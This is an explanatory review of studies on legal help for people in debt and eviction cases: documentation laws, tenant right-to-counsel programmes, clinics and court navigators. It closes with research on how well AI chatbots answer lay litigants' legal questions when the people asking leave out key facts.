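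The law may also have had the unwanted effect of leaving fewer defendants with a lawyer. Among defendants who responded, the share with a lawyer fell by 15 percentage points in debt buyers' cases relative to lenders' cases. Aneja and colleagues suggest that people who receive a complaint with more documents attached may conclude that a lawyer can't help them. Only 8 percent of defendants respond, so the drop affects about one case in a hundred.

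Texas changed its court rules in 2013 with the same aim, but the results were weaker. The Debt Collection Lab found no significant change in filings, judgment amounts, time to judgment or dismissals. Its *More Paper in Texas* reports that the share of defendants with a lawyer also fell in Texas, by 5 percentage points among people sued by debt buyers relative to people sued by lenders. Documentation laws differ from state to state, so the gains in California may have depended on details such as the judge's review.

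Lenders have long objected that such rules make debts harder to collect and so make credit scarcer for everyone. Some studies of other restrictions on debt collectors support this objection. But *Debt Documentation Requirements in State Courts and Access to Credit*, which compared states with and without documentation rules, found no fall in the number of open credit cards, access to cards or total card debt after the rules took effect.

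## What happened when cities gave tenants a right to a lawyer

A law that gives tenants a right to a lawyer applies to a whole city, so no lottery decides who gets one. Researchers have to compare places that have the right with places that don't, much as Aneja and colleagues compared debt buyers with lenders after California changed its documentation rules.

The best opportunities to measure the effect come from cities that introduce the right in stages, because ZIP codes that don't have it yet can serve as the comparison. These can be richer or poorer than the ZIP codes that went first, but eviction trends in the two groups must have been similar beforehand. If a city starts where evictions are already falling fastest, the comparison will overstate the lawyers' effect, because some of the decline would have happened without them.

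Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the law, so researchers check whether the places had similar trends in earlier years. Similar trends are reassuring, but they can't rule out a later change that affected only one of the places.

### New York City, a few ZIP codes at a time

New York's 2017 law promised full representation to tenants with household incomes up to twice the federal poverty line, which was $53,300 for a family of three in 2025. Tenants above that limit were to get a single consultation. The city started with ten ZIP codes that already had a smaller legal aid scheme, then added five a year, choosing areas with many eviction cases and families entering shelters.

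In *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court*, Cassidy and Currie (2022) studied 727,692 eviction cases that landlords filed between January 2016 and June 2019, when a new state law changed the rules for everybody. The share of tenants with a lawyer rose from 9 to 17 percent in the ZIP codes chosen for the programme and stayed at about 7 percent elsewhere. After adjusting for differences in buildings, landlords and neighbourhoods, they estimated that the programme raised the share by 12.4 percentage points where it took effect.

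Only 12.4 in every 100 tenants in those ZIP codes gained a lawyer, and judgments giving the landlord possession fell by only 4 percentage points across all cases. If the tenants who gained a lawyer account for that whole fall, having one cut their chance of such a judgment by about 32 percentage points.

| | All cases where the programme had started | Tenants who had a lawyer because of it | The same estimate, comparing cases at the same address |
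|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment for possession | −4.0 points | −32.1 points | −33.4 points |
| Eviction warrant issued | −4.0 points | −32.3 points | −34.0 points |
| Eviction carried out by a city marshal | −1.0 point | −8.4 points | −5.8 points (could be chance) |

Having a lawyer also cut the average amount a tenant owed under a judgment by $877. The average in 2016 was $1,277 among cases with any activity after filing. Having a lawyer also delayed judgments by almost three months.

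The evidence on actual evictions is the weakest. The estimate became uncertain when Cassidy and Currie compared cases at the same address, and when they used the number of households the programme served in each ZIP code. When they looked only at the ten months on either side of the start date, judgments and warrants dropped abruptly but evictions did not. Marshals carry out evictions in few cases, and on only about a quarter of warrants, because most tenants settle or leave first. Court records don't show how many of the other tenants had to move. The study is strong evidence that lawyers prevented judgments and much weaker evidence that they kept people in their homes. The Memphis survey had similar results.

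The Community Service Society, which supports the programme, made a simpler comparison. Its *Right to Counsel and Stronger Rent Laws Helped Reduce Evictions in 2019* reports that evictions fell by 29 percent over three years in the programme's ZIP codes and by 16 percent in similar ones. The programme's ZIP codes therefore had about 15 percent fewer evictions than if they had seen the same fall as the similar ones. Cassidy and Currie's estimate of a one-percentage-point fall is close to this, at about 13 percent of the 2016 rate, but neither estimate rules out a much smaller effect.

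Cassidy and Currie checked whether their results could be wrong because landlords had started filing different kinds of cases once tenants had lawyers. Only one of 53 characteristics of the cases and buildings changed noticeably. They also checked whether lawyers had merely postponed the problem. In the 15 months after a filing, landlords did not bring more cases at the same addresses, and the tenants' advantage remained.

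The estimated effect of 32 points per lawyer could be too high. Court officials told the researchers that the records miss some lawyers who join a case late. In the worst case, the programme would have raised representation by 22.5 points instead of 12.4, and the effect per lawyer would be nearer 18 points.

Cassidy and Currie also dated the start of the programme in each group of ZIP codes from the month when representation rose sharply. Where it never did, as in some ZIP codes in Queens and Brooklyn, they counted the programme as not having started. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of having a lawyer, but it overstates the effect of the law as a policy, since a city can pass one and see little change in some neighbourhoods.

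The calculation also assumes that the programme improved results only for tenants whose files list a lawyer. Some others may have had partial help, such as a single consultation, and done better because of it. The 32 points would then include their gains and overstate the effect of full representation.

The types of judgment that fell suggest how the lawyers helped. Judgments based on a settlement fell by about 23 percentage points among tenants who had a lawyer because of the programme, which suggests that fewer of them accepted the landlord's terms in the hallway. Judgments against tenants who had answered but then missed a court date fell by 8 points, since a lawyer can appear for the client.

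The programme did nothing for tenants who never answered, because tenants normally met the lawyers at their first court date. The Furman Center's *Do Lawyers Matter?*, a summary of an earlier study of the same rollout, reports that answering became much more common across the city, with no clear difference between the programme's ZIP codes and the others.

### Kansas City and two small neighbours

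In June 2022, Kansas City, Missouri, began offering free lawyers to all tenants facing eviction, whatever their income. The program started citywide on the same day, so no part of the city could serve as a comparison. In *Investigating the Impact of Kansas City's Tenant Right to Counsel Program*, Wang, McMurtry and Han compared Kansas City with Raytown and Grandview, two small cities that it almost surrounds. Both have similar rents and racial mix to Kansas City, and their eviction cases go through the same county's courts.

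The share of Kansas City tenants with a lawyer rose from 6 to 20 percent, while in the neighbouring cities it stayed at about 5 percent. Eviction judgments fell from 61 to 51 percent of cases in Kansas City and from 60 to 52 percent in the neighbouring cities. Wang and colleagues estimate that the programme cut eviction judgments by 2.2 percentage points and default judgments by 0.8 points.

These effects are small, and the evidence for them is weaker than the published margins of error suggest. Those margins are a small fraction of a point, but the neighbouring cities had only about 4,200 cases between them, few enough that chance alone could move the estimates by about three points in either direction. The figure for defaults also depends heavily on the method. Simple subtraction gives a fall of about four points, but most of it disappears once the researchers adjust for the month of filing.

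Wang and colleagues also tested whether the places they compared had parallel trends before the law. Trends in eviction filings, tenants' representation and the length of cases were not parallel, so the researchers treat their estimates for those three outcomes as descriptive. Trends in eviction judgments passed the test only narrowly.

The neighbouring cities may not have been a clean comparison either. Local legal aid lawyers said that, after the law passed, judges in the county received more training on tenants' rights and began to enforce a rule that landlords must attach the lease and a payment record to a claim for unpaid rent. Those changes would have helped tenants in Raytown and Grandview too, hiding part of the programme's benefit. But the programme may also have drawn lawyers away from the neighbouring cities, making Kansas City look better by comparison. Missouri's pandemic rent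 programme took applications until January 2023, which complicates the comparison in both periods.

A study of Tulsa will have even fewer places to compare. According to the plan for *Legal Aid in the Eviction Context*, dated October 2025, the programme offered lawyers throughout two ZIP codes, but not in two others, from September 2022 until it went citywide in April 2024. The researchers call this random assignment, but they also report that officials picked the two ZIP codes for their high eviction rates. With only four areas, the researchers say they have to rely on the assumption of parallel trends anyway. They had not yet looked at the results when they wrote the plan.

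### Washington State and the tenants who don't respond

In 2021 Washington became the first state to guarantee lawyers to low-income tenants facing eviction, and judges there must offer one to tenants who qualify. Even so, nearly 40 percent of the cases filed in early 2024 ended in default, and 45 percent of tenants had a lawyer, compared with 97 percent of landlords, according to PRB's *Legal Aid for Evicted Tenants Shows Health Benefits*, a summary of research by Will von Geldern.

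von Geldern (2026), in *From Policy to Practice*, investigated why so many tenants never reached the lawyers. He used a large language model to extract information from 195,050 documents in 8,234 eviction cases in Pierce County, which includes the city of Tacoma. Tenants who sent a written response or came to the first hearing were much more likely to get a lawyer and did better in their cases. Some of that must reflect the kind of tenant who responds, but it also shows how the programme works. The right to a lawyer takes effect at a point that many tenants never reach.

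Tenants in Washington have seven days to respond to a summons. A landlord may deliver the summons before filing the case, so a tenant who calls the court may find no record of a case. Von Geldern also interviewed 23 tenants who had judgments against them before they reached a lawyer. He concluded that most of the difficulty came from the eviction process, not from how the legal aid programme was set up.

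He then randomized a postcard that explained the hearing and the help available. It clearly raised attendance at hearings and seems to have slightly raised the share of tenants whom staff screened for a free lawyer. Unlike the accounts of the Boston letters, his study also shows how the cases ended, and the postcard's effects on those results were small enough to be chance. Its benefit shrank at each step, and it was not enough on its own to fulfill the state's promise. His estimates suggest a modest gain in results, which a larger trial might confirm.

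### When the lawyers ran short

In New York, cases piled up while the state's eviction moratorium was in force, and lawyers could not keep up once the courts fully reopened in 2022. The New York City Comptroller reports that active cases rose from about 33,000 in March 2020 to 177,000 in March 2024. By March 2025, only 30 percent of tenants facing eviction had a lawyer. The share with a lawyer fell most in the Bronx, from 81 percent in 2021 to 31 percent in 2024. Some legal aid offices lost between a fifth and half of their staff each year.

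The city also changed the mix of help it asked these offices to provide. Between fiscal years 2019 and 2024, its target for full representation rose by 51 percent, to about 24,500 households. Its target for brief legal assistance, a single consultation, rose by 475 percent. Targets don't show how many people got either kind of help, but most of the planned growth was in advice.

In Kansas City, one legal aid office told Wang and colleagues that it had turned away nearly 30 percent of the tenants who asked for help since 2023. Each of its lawyers could take two to four new cases a week. Staff referred the tenants they turned away, including some with a right to a lawyer, to a state website with a program that helps people write their own court documents. One office had also given advice from tables in the courthouse, but stopped for lack of staff and money.

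The Comptroller cites the city's figure that 89 percent of fully represented households in fiscal year 2024 could stay in their homes, but there is no matching figure for tenants who had only a consultation or no help. The 89 percent therefore doesn't show how much the lawyers helped, and neither does Legal Aid of Nebraska's success rate. In Cassidy and Currie's data, marshals carried out evictions in only about 8 percent of the 2016 cases, when few tenants had lawyers. That figure isn't directly comparable with the city's, because many other tenants moved out before a marshal came.

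Cassidy and Currie's results may also overstate what a New York lawyer can do now. Before the pandemic, the city usually processed applications for emergency rent money in 30 to 60 days. Lawyers told the Comptroller's office that processing can now take 10 to 12 months. In the Memphis trial by Caspi and Rafkin, lawyers achieved far less once rent money ran out.

None of these studies separates the effects of brief help from those of full representation. Under New York's law, households just under the income limit have a right to full representation and those just over it have a right to a consultation, so comparing the two groups would show how much full representation adds. But the court data that Cassidy and Currie used contain no incomes and no names that would let researchers look incomes up.

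*Forced Out?* (Buenaventura and Heaton, 2025) used an income limit in the same way to study whether offices funded by the Legal Services Corporation help people keep their housing. These offices can generally help only households with incomes below 125 percent of the poverty line. The researchers used census data on millions of households on both sides of that limit, along with other comparisons, and estimated that the offices let 75,000 households a year keep their housing, at a cost of roughly $2,000 per prevented move.

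This is the best estimate of what ordinary legal aid does nationally. Legal aid offices mostly give advice, so the estimate covers a mixture of help much like what tenants now get under a stretched right to counsel. It would be wrong if another benefit stopped at the same income. It is also large, equal to about one prevented move for every ten cases of any kind that these offices close in a year, and only some of those cases are about housing.

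### Higher rents for other tenants

A right to counsel costs landlords money, because cases take longer, tenants may not pay rent in the meantime, and the landlord's own lawyer has more to do. Landlords may recover some of this by raising rents for all tenants. Collinson, Humphries and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections*, using rents advertised on StreetEasy, a large New York rental site. They compared apartments within 1,000 metres of a border between a ZIP code that had the right to counsel and one that didn't have it yet. Rents a few streets apart are more likely to follow the same trend than rents in different parts of the city, and advertised rents on the two sides had moved together in the two years before the right took effect.

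In the first year of the programme, advertised rents rose by $6 to $17 a month more on the side with free lawyers, though some of those estimates could be due to chance. By the second year the gap was $22 to $38, or 0.9 to 1.6 percent of the average rent, and was clear in all four versions of the analysis. Rents tended to rise most where landlords had filed the most eviction cases, as one would expect if the lawyers were the cause.

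Collinson and colleagues found no sign that landlords had become choosier about tenants, since the credit scores of people moving in did not change. Condominium conversions and permits for major building work were slightly more common, so a few apartments may have left the rental market.

They then weighed the higher rents against what tenants gained in court:

- Tenants who get a lawyer stay in their homes almost three months longer and are less likely to have a judgment against them. The researchers' earlier work links a judgment to lost earnings and time in a shelter. Averaged over all renters in the area, these gains are worth about $7 a month per household.
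- The help arrives when people have usually just lost income and need it most. This insurance value adds about $2.
- Higher rents cost the average household about $21, even using the smallest estimate of the increase.

By this calculation, the average tenant household was about $12 a month worse off. The researchers also estimate that the programme cost landlords at least $14 to $18 a month per tenant. Part of that cost was legal fees and time in court, a loss to landlords that tenants did not gain.

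The result does not depend much on how strongly tenants dislike risk. It would change if the gains in court were more than twice as large or the rent increase less than half as large. It would also nearly disappear if the programme raised representation by 25 percentage points instead of 12.4. Cassidy and Currie worry that the records missed some lawyers, but this would not change the total gain, because more tenants would have had a lawyer and each lawyer would have achieved less. Only a real increase in the number of lawyers would raise the gains, and landlords would probably respond by raising rents further.

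Two other objections are stronger. The $12 increase applies to a renter who pays the new advertised price. About half of New York's rental units have regulated rents, so many existing tenants would not have paid the increase, at least not at once. The calculation also puts no value on relief from stress, the benefit Memphis tenants mentioned most often, but including it would add little. If one renter household in ten faced an eviction case each year, 12.4 percent of those gained a lawyer, and each valued the lawyer at the Memphis average of $691, the benefit would come to about 70 cents a month per renter household.

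The calculation also leaves out savings on shelters and the cost of the lawyers. It covers tenants as a group, so a policymaker who cares most about the families closest to homelessness could accept the estimates and still support the programme.

The rent increase was measured in the early years of a partial programme. Collinson and colleagues note that tenants who expected trouble with the rent may have moved into the covered ZIP codes and pushed up rents there, an effect that would end once the whole city was covered. But a citywide programme could also raise rents more, because landlords would no longer compete with landlords in uncovered areas. The researchers found broadly similar effects on advertised rents in Connecticut, so New York's geography is less likely to explain the increase. Abramson, whose model of the rental market also predicts higher rents, attributes the problem to lasting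 losses of income, because extra months in the home do not help those tenants catch up.

Some supporters of the programme believe the opposite about rents, though they were not replying to Collinson and colleagues. A statement in the New York City Office of Civil Justice's *OCJ UA Public Hearing 2025 Written Statements* (2025) credits the right to counsel with lowering rents and forcing landlords to make repairs. Both claims about rents can be true, because a lawyer may win a rent reduction for one client while landlords ask more from the next applicant.

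Cassidy and Currie also found no sign that eviction cases came from higher-rent areas after the programme began, or that the sums landlords claimed had changed. But their neighbourhood rents were five-year averages that stayed fixed throughout the study, so the data could not have shown a 1 percent rise in rents.

A trial of a few hundred tenants could not have detected these rent increases. A landlord sets the next tenant's rent without knowing whether that tenant will fall behind, and allows for the average cost of eviction cases. The Memphis lottery offered lawyers to roughly 400 tenants over almost two years, too few to change what landlords expect. Even if rents had risen, the lottery's winners and losers would have faced the same increase because they were looking for homes in the same city, so comparing them would have shown no difference. Researchers need to compare whole neighbourhoods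 with and without the programme, and need thousands of rental advertisements to detect a change of about 1 percent.

A randomized trial can miss benefits for the same reason. If Kansas City's judges now dismiss cases in which the landlord hasn't attached a lease, they do it for tenants with and without lawyers. Comparing the two groups in a lottery there would therefore miss this benefit of the right to counsel.

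## Comparisons without random assignment: advice, form help and court navigators

Few partial help programmes choose their clients by lottery or open in one half of a city before the other. Much of what lawyers and courts believe about clinics, hotlines and courthouse helpers therefore rests on comparing people who used the help with people who didn't.

Lawyers can distort such comparisons by choosing their cases. Greiner (2019) writes that when offices decide which survivors of domestic violence to represent in full, the lawyers often ask which protection orders they can win rather than where a lawyer would change the result.

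### How useless help can look effective

An invented example shows how this affects the figures. Suppose 1,000 tenants face eviction, 400 with strong cases and 600 with weak ones. Half the tenants with strong cases will keep their homes, and so will a tenth of those with weak cases. An advice service takes 200 clients, and its staff prefer strong cases, but its help doesn't change anyone's result.

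| | Clients of the service who kept the home | Other tenants who kept the home |
|---|---|---|
| Strong cases | 80 of 160 (50%) | 120 of 240 (50%) |
| Weak cases | 4 of 40 (10%) | 56 of 560 (10%) |
| All cases | 84 of 200 (42%) | 176 of 800 (22%) |

The service could truthfully advertise that its clients keep their homes almost twice as often as other tenants.

Court files don't show which cases are strong, so researchers can't simply compare strong cases with strong cases. Suppose the files hold a rough clue, such as the amount of rent owed, that correctly sorts three quarters of the cases into strong and weak. Comparing only tenants with the same clue shrinks the gap from 20 points to about 16. Even among these tenants, the service's clients are more likely to have a strong case.

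Selection can also hide a real benefit. If the 200 clients were people in serious trouble, with 20 strong cases and 180 weak ones, 14 percent of them would keep their homes without help, compared with 29 percent of everyone else. A service that raised the clients' rate to 24 percent would still look worse than no help.

### A lawyer who only drafts the answer

Steinberg's *In Pursuit of Justice?* (2011) examines evictions in San Mateo County, California. At the local legal aid society's clinics, a lawyer interviewed each tenant, often for an hour or more, and wrote the answer to the lawsuit. The tenant then filed it and handled the rest of the case alone, except that about half of the 96 tenants in this group had a lawyer negotiate for them once in the courthouse hallway.

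Steinberg compared them with 305 tenants who had no legal help and 20 whom Stanford's law school clinic represented in full. The first two groups came from all the eviction cases that landlords filed in the county between May and August 2009. Steinberg had supervised cases at the Stanford clinic.

| San Mateo County evictions | No legal help | Lawyer drafted the answer | Full representation |
|---|---|---|---|
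| Default judgment | 51% | 3% | 0% |
| Kept the home | 14% | 18% | 55% |
| Average days before moving out, if the tenant lost the home | 47 | 54 | 97 |
| Tenant paid the landlord | 61% | 71% | 0% |
| Landlord paid the tenant | 2% | 0% | 55% |

Steinberg concluded that the drafted answers got tenants into the court process but did not improve their results. However, every row below the first leaves out tenants who defaulted, so those rows compare nearly all the clinic's clients with only the half of unassisted tenants who avoided default on their own. The drafted answers may have helped mostly by preventing defaults, which these rows can't show.

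Among cases with a known ending, if every default counts as a lost home, roughly 3 percent of tenants without help kept their homes, compared with roughly 17 percent of those with a drafted answer. This 14-point gap probably overstates the benefit of help, because people who go to a clinic want to fight, and some tenants who default have already decided to leave. The 4-point gap in the table probably understates the benefit, unless tenants went to the clinic because they had weak cases, as Steinberg thinks possible. The 4-point gap also rests on only about 120 tenants, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 9 points worse to 17 points better. Neither figure covers the many cases that landlords dropped or left unresolved.

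The unassisted tenants were also more likely to live in homes that a bank had taken over after a foreclosure (about 30 percent, compared with 20 percent of the clinic's clients). Tenants in these homes defaulted more often, sometimes because the court papers had gone to the former owner, and banks seldom asked for rent. This difference may partly explain why the clinic seemed to prevent defaults and why its clients seemed to do worse on payments.

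Once tenants were in the case, the quality of their paperwork made little difference. Nearly all the drafted answers raised a legally recognised defence, compared with 59 percent of the answers that tenants wrote alone. Yet 16 percent of tenants with a recognised defence kept their homes, compared with 14 percent of those without one. None of the more than 125 tenants who asked for a jury trial got one. Most cases ended in settlements, where a good written defence may matter less than how soon the tenant will leave.

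The one-time negotiators did not improve the results either. Fourteen percent of tenants who had one kept their homes, compared with 20 percent of those who had only a drafted answer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Steinberg suggests that landlords had little reason to offer more because they knew the tenant would have no lawyer at trial. The Stanford clinic's clients who kept their homes did so by winning in court. But the clinic's 55 percent is a poor measure of what a lawyer adds, since the clinic chose its cases. For six months of the study period it refused cases about unpaid rent, which must partly explain why none of its clients paid their landlords.

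Answering the lawsuit could also cost tenants money. Those who defaulted moved out after 21 days on average, and 9 percent had to pay the landlord. Those who stayed in the case without full representation by a lawyer had 51 days on average, but 67 percent had to pay, and the average payment was $4,197. Some of that was rent for the extra weeks, but more than half of these tenants agreed to pay, or had to pay, more than the rent and damages they could have owed. Landlords could have sought money from tenants who defaulted but seldom did. A service that drafts answers and then withdraws may therefore give its clients about an extra month and a small chance of staying in their homes, but leave them in debt.

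### Advice at the courthouse and by phone

The evidence for advice without a drafted document is even weaker. In a 2001 study that Steinberg summarises, UCLA researchers compared 50 tenants who had used a self-help centre at the Van Nuys courthouse in Los Angeles with 50 who had not. Volunteer lawyers at the centre gave one-time advice. The 21 advised tenants who settled got no better terms than the 18 unadvised tenants who did, but the groups were so small that the study could have detected only a very large gain. The researchers thought most of the tenants had no good defence.

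They also credited the centre with cutting the court's default rate from 58 to 51 percent in a year. The centre cannot have caused the whole drop, because it served only a tenth of the tenants. It would have had to prevent 70 defaults among every 100 clients, when only 58 in every 100 tenants had defaulted the year before. About half of the few clients the researchers interviewed said they would not have come to court without the centre. If the same share of all its clients would have stayed away, the centre could explain at most 5 of the 7 percentage points.

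Learning what happened to people who got advice by phone is even harder, because court files don't record the calls. Researchers have to call people back, and those who answer may be the ones whose cases went well. Steinberg describes a Maryland project that had this problem, in which law students advised people in divorce and custody cases. Clients rated the advice 8.3 out of 10 at first and 8.8 after the final order, but no more than 6 percent responded at the stages in between. Satisfaction was highest in simple cases where the client was plainly entitled to the order. That helps in deciding whom to advise, but it doesn't show that anyone won because of the advice.

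Comparing callers who got only advice with callers who got more help is no more reliable. In a grant report that Steinberg cites, a programme reported that 15 percent of tenants who got only advice kept their homes, compared with 58 percent of those who also had a lawyer's help in mediation. Tenants who had given up or moved out never reached mediation, so they lowered only the advice group's rate. The Philadelphia divorce lottery is better evidence on phone help, and its result was discouraging.

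### New York's court navigators

Court navigators, non-lawyers who accompany litigants, can do more than phone advisers because they are in the courthouse. New York City began three pilot projects in 2014 that let navigators sit in on talks with the landlord's lawyer and answer a judge's factual questions, but not give legal advice.

Sandefur and Clarke (2016), in *Roles Beyond Lawyers*, evaluated the projects, which differed mainly in how long a navigator stayed with a case:

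- Access to Justice navigators were volunteers, mostly college students with three hours of training, who accompanied any litigant who asked for help that day.
- Housing Court Answers navigators were volunteers too. They approached tenants in the line at the clerk's office in Brooklyn and took them through the court's checklist of defences.
- University Settlement navigators were paid caseworkers who followed a Brooklyn tenant's case to the end and beyond, and who also applied for benefits and rent grants.

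Sandefur and Clarke drew 181 files from the same Brooklyn courtroom, most of them before the same judge.

| Brooklyn eviction cases | No recorded help | Accompanied for a day | Helped with the answer | Caseworker for the whole case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent claimed | $3,154 | $4,165 | $3,225 | $3,887 |
| Defences raised | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Settlement addressed a defence | 39% | 42% | 73% | 73% |
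| Judge ordered repairs | 41% | 52% | 63% | 60% |
| Judgment against the tenant on file | 59% | 86% | 74% | 63% |

Tenants whom a volunteer navigator accompanied for a day did worse than those with no help, but selection probably explains that. Their landlords claimed about $1,000 more, and their cases lasted twice as long. Sandefur and Clarke thought that the tenants who accepted help were those in serious difficulty, and that such brief contact did not affect results. The navigators' benefit, if any, was in how tenants felt. In a survey of 75 people who had just seen a judge or clerk, everyone with a navigator said they had been able to tell their side, compared with 64 percent of those without help. The two groups were equally likely to think they had been treated fairly.

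The results for help with the answer are more persuasive. These cases resembled the unassisted ones in rent claimed and length, and the navigators approached everyone in the line, so selection bias was less likely. People who accepted help from a stranger may still have been more determined than those who refused. The checklist probably did cause tenants to raise more defences, and raising a defence about disrepair could plausibly lead to an order for repairs. But no tenant in any group got a rent reduction for bad conditions, almost all had to pay the landlord, and those with help had judgments against them at least as often as those without. As in San Mateo, the help had more effect on the paperwork than on who won.

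University Settlement reported that marshals evicted none of its clients in the first year and that 96 percent kept their housing. Across the city, marshals carried out about one eviction for every nine cases filed. This comparison favours the caseworkers, because the citywide figure includes tenants who never came to court, while the project's clients had all come to file an answer and lived in rent-stabilised apartments. The project also looked for cases where it could make a difference, including tenants who qualified for rent subsidies. But it also sought out people with limited English, cognitive difficulties or large arrears, who might have done worse than average without help.

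Any benefit from the caseworkers probably came from their work outside the courtroom. Their clients had judgments on file about as often as tenants without help, but the percentages imply only about 30 files in one group and 46 in the other, so the comparison could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. The caseworkers found money for rent, and a tenant with a judgment can still avoid eviction by paying. Lawyers in Memphis also achieved far more while rent money was available. According to WNYC's *For Tenants in Housing Court, Study Finds 'Navigators' Can Be Good Alternatives*, $228,000 covered the pilots through 2017, including three full-time navigators and part of the cost of other staff.

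### What lawyers do that others might copy

If lawyers win mainly by knowing difficult law, a caseworker or a form can't replace them. The sociologist Sandefur has tried to find out whether they do by pooling studies that compare people with and without lawyers. *The Impact of Counsel* (Sandefur, 2010) combined 12 American studies of 72,337 cases that a court or tribunal had heard and decided. People with lawyers won more often in every study.

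Sandefur measured the gap as an odds ratio. The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so someone with a 20 percent chance has odds of 0.25. An odds ratio of 4 would raise those odds to 1, which is a 50 percent chance. The 12 ratios ranged from 1.19 to 13.79. The Manhattan trial, the only study in the pool that used a lottery, had a ratio of 4.4. That shows a lawyer can make a large difference to tenants who come to court, but it doesn't confirm the other 11 ratios, which she warns selection may have inflated. Nine tenths of the cases were asylum claims, so her averages, which give large studies more weight, are a poor guide to debt or eviction cases.

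Sandefur (2015), in *Elements of Professional Expertise*, revisited the question using 17 studies covering about 18,000 cases. She separated substantive expertise (knowledge of legal doctrine and procedure) from relational expertise (knowing how to work with the people who run a court). Because the studies varied so much in design, she compared broad ranges of possible effects. Liu, writing in Jotwell, where legal scholars review each other's work, explains that knowing doctrine mattered less than knowing basic procedure, and that lawyers' impact was largest in the least complex fields of law. Lawyers also seemed to make courts, especially ordinary trial courts, follow their own rules.

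Sandefur gave a plainer explanation in the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Attorneys in civil courts make bigger impact working the system*. She said lawyers help because they "understand how to move paper around" and use the phrases the law requires. Crowded eviction and immigration courts often ignore their own procedures and rules of evidence, and a lawyer's arrival makes everyone stop and consider applying the law.

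The evidence for this account is indirect, because nobody varied the difficulty of the law while holding the clients constant. Liu notes that people in complex cases are often experienced litigants who need a lawyer less, which would produce the same pattern. The pooled studies also cover only cases that reached a decision, but most debt and eviction cases end in default or settlement, the stages where a cheap helper would usually step in.

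Sandefur also compared lawyers with non-lawyers who represent people in hearings, such as paralegals, social workers and union representatives. Lawyers did better on average, but their advantage over these advocates was much smaller than their advantage over people on their own. This is the best support in her work for cheaper helpers, although advocates, like lawyers, may choose promising cases. The null result in the Boston trial of unemployment appeals, where the advocates were law students, is another reason for caution.

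Those advocates also speak for their clients, which a leaflet, a drafted answer or a New York navigator cannot do. The procedural half of Sandefur's claim fits the Philadelphia divorces and the near disappearance of defaults among the San Mateo clinic's clients. A trained non-lawyer could probably do much of the procedural work. The other half is harder to delegate, because it depends on the judge and the opposing lawyer expecting the helper to object when they break the rules. San Mateo landlords did not expect that of a lawyer who would be gone by the trial.

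Helpers who lack a lawyer's standing also depend on the court's goodwill. In one New York courthouse where the judge welcomed volunteer navigators, 89 percent of them reported regularly going with litigants to see the judge, while none did in another where the judge was hostile to the project.

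## Tests of AI legal help with lay users

A chatbot is available at any hour and can explain a court form in plain words, so it could do some of a court navigator's procedural work. For that to help a litigant, the model has to get the law right, and the person has to give it the relevant facts and then do something useful with the reply, such as filing an answer on time. Researchers have mostly tested whether models get the law right. A few have studied what lay people type, and hardly anyone has studied what they do with the reply.

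### Clean legal questions

Models do well on well-posed questions. Vals AI (2025), a company that tests AI products, asked specialist legal products and ChatGPT legal research questions, and both gave highly accurate answers. The legal products were better at citing relevant and valid sources, by 6 points on average. ChatGPT's sources were better only on questions that needed the latest information. The test dates from October 2025, and models have improved since.

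Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that such scores are poor evidence of how well a model can help people without lawyers. Before a test question reaches the model, someone with legal training has picked out the relevant facts and made clear what stage the case has reached. The score is therefore an upper bound on what the model can do for someone who has to describe the problem alone. They cite an experiment in which lay people and lawyers wrote up the same claims on a mock court website. The lay people were worse at reporting legally important details, and retired judges, who didn't know who had written what, generally rated the lay people's claims lower.

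Lou and Shin also ran their own small test, with 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a collection of law school exam questions. They put a typing error in every second, third or fourth word, or surrounded the questions with sentences about beautiful scenery. Accuracy generally fell, and the ranking of the models changed. But a score on 100 questions can move several points by chance, and they tested only GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, three small models from 2024 and 2025. The distorted questions still contained every fact needed for the answer, which a real litigant's question may not.

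### What lay people leave out

In *LexPilot*, published in October 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues tested directly for missing facts. They gave 16 undergraduates, eight of them law students, 50 real Chinese civil cases each. For each case, the student read the plaintiff's claims and the facts for two minutes, put them away, and wrote to a legal assistant as if they were the plaintiff. The outcome of each case depended on two disputed points, and legal experts had marked the facts that decided them.

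The lay students included 68 percent of those facts and the law students 87 percent, in messages of similar length. The lay students left out at least one decisive fact in 176 of their 400 messages, compared with 83 of 400 for the law students.

With eight people in each group, a few careful or careless writers could account for part of the gap. The task also tested memory. A tenant knows their own case better than a student who has read about it for two minutes, and can photograph the lease and court papers for the chatbot. But the students were well educated and started from a tidy account of facts a court had already established, while a tenant has to choose the relevant facts from months of events. The students also wrote only as plaintiffs, whereas people sued for eviction or debt have to work out which facts would make a defence.

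Zhang and colleagues then gave the incomplete messages to GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5. Only 4 to 7 percent of the replies pointed out that information was missing, and 27 to 35 percent gave general advice that covered several possibilities. The rest, around 60 to 68 percent, predicted the result outright or gave general advice that didn't account for the missing information.

In one case, a neighbour's sheep had eaten a farmer's crops, and the farmer had taken one of her sheep in return. The police mediated, and both signed a document. The neighbour later took 500 bundles of his cornstalks, and the farmer asked Kimi-K2.5 whether he could sue for their value. It replied that he absolutely could, and told him which papers to take to court. It didn't ask what the document said, although the document might have given the neighbour the cornstalks.

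For their main test, Zhang and colleagues used newer models and 432 court judgments. For each case, they wrote two versions of a client's conversation with a lawyer, one complete and one without the decisive facts. The models had to predict whether the court had granted each claim in full, in part or not at all. The table shows how well the models' predictions matched the courts' decisions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

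| | Facts missing | Facts missing, but the model could ask questions | All the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Average of five open models | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

Asking questions recovered between a quarter and two fifths of what the top three models had lost, but the questions had to be good. When Claude Opus 5 asked about the wrong things, its score fell to 0.39, lower than when it asked nothing. In another part of the test, where it was instructed to ask a question, it asked at least one useful question in only 74 percent of the incomplete cases. Models had the most trouble with disputes about how much money someone owed, the issue in many debt and rent cases.

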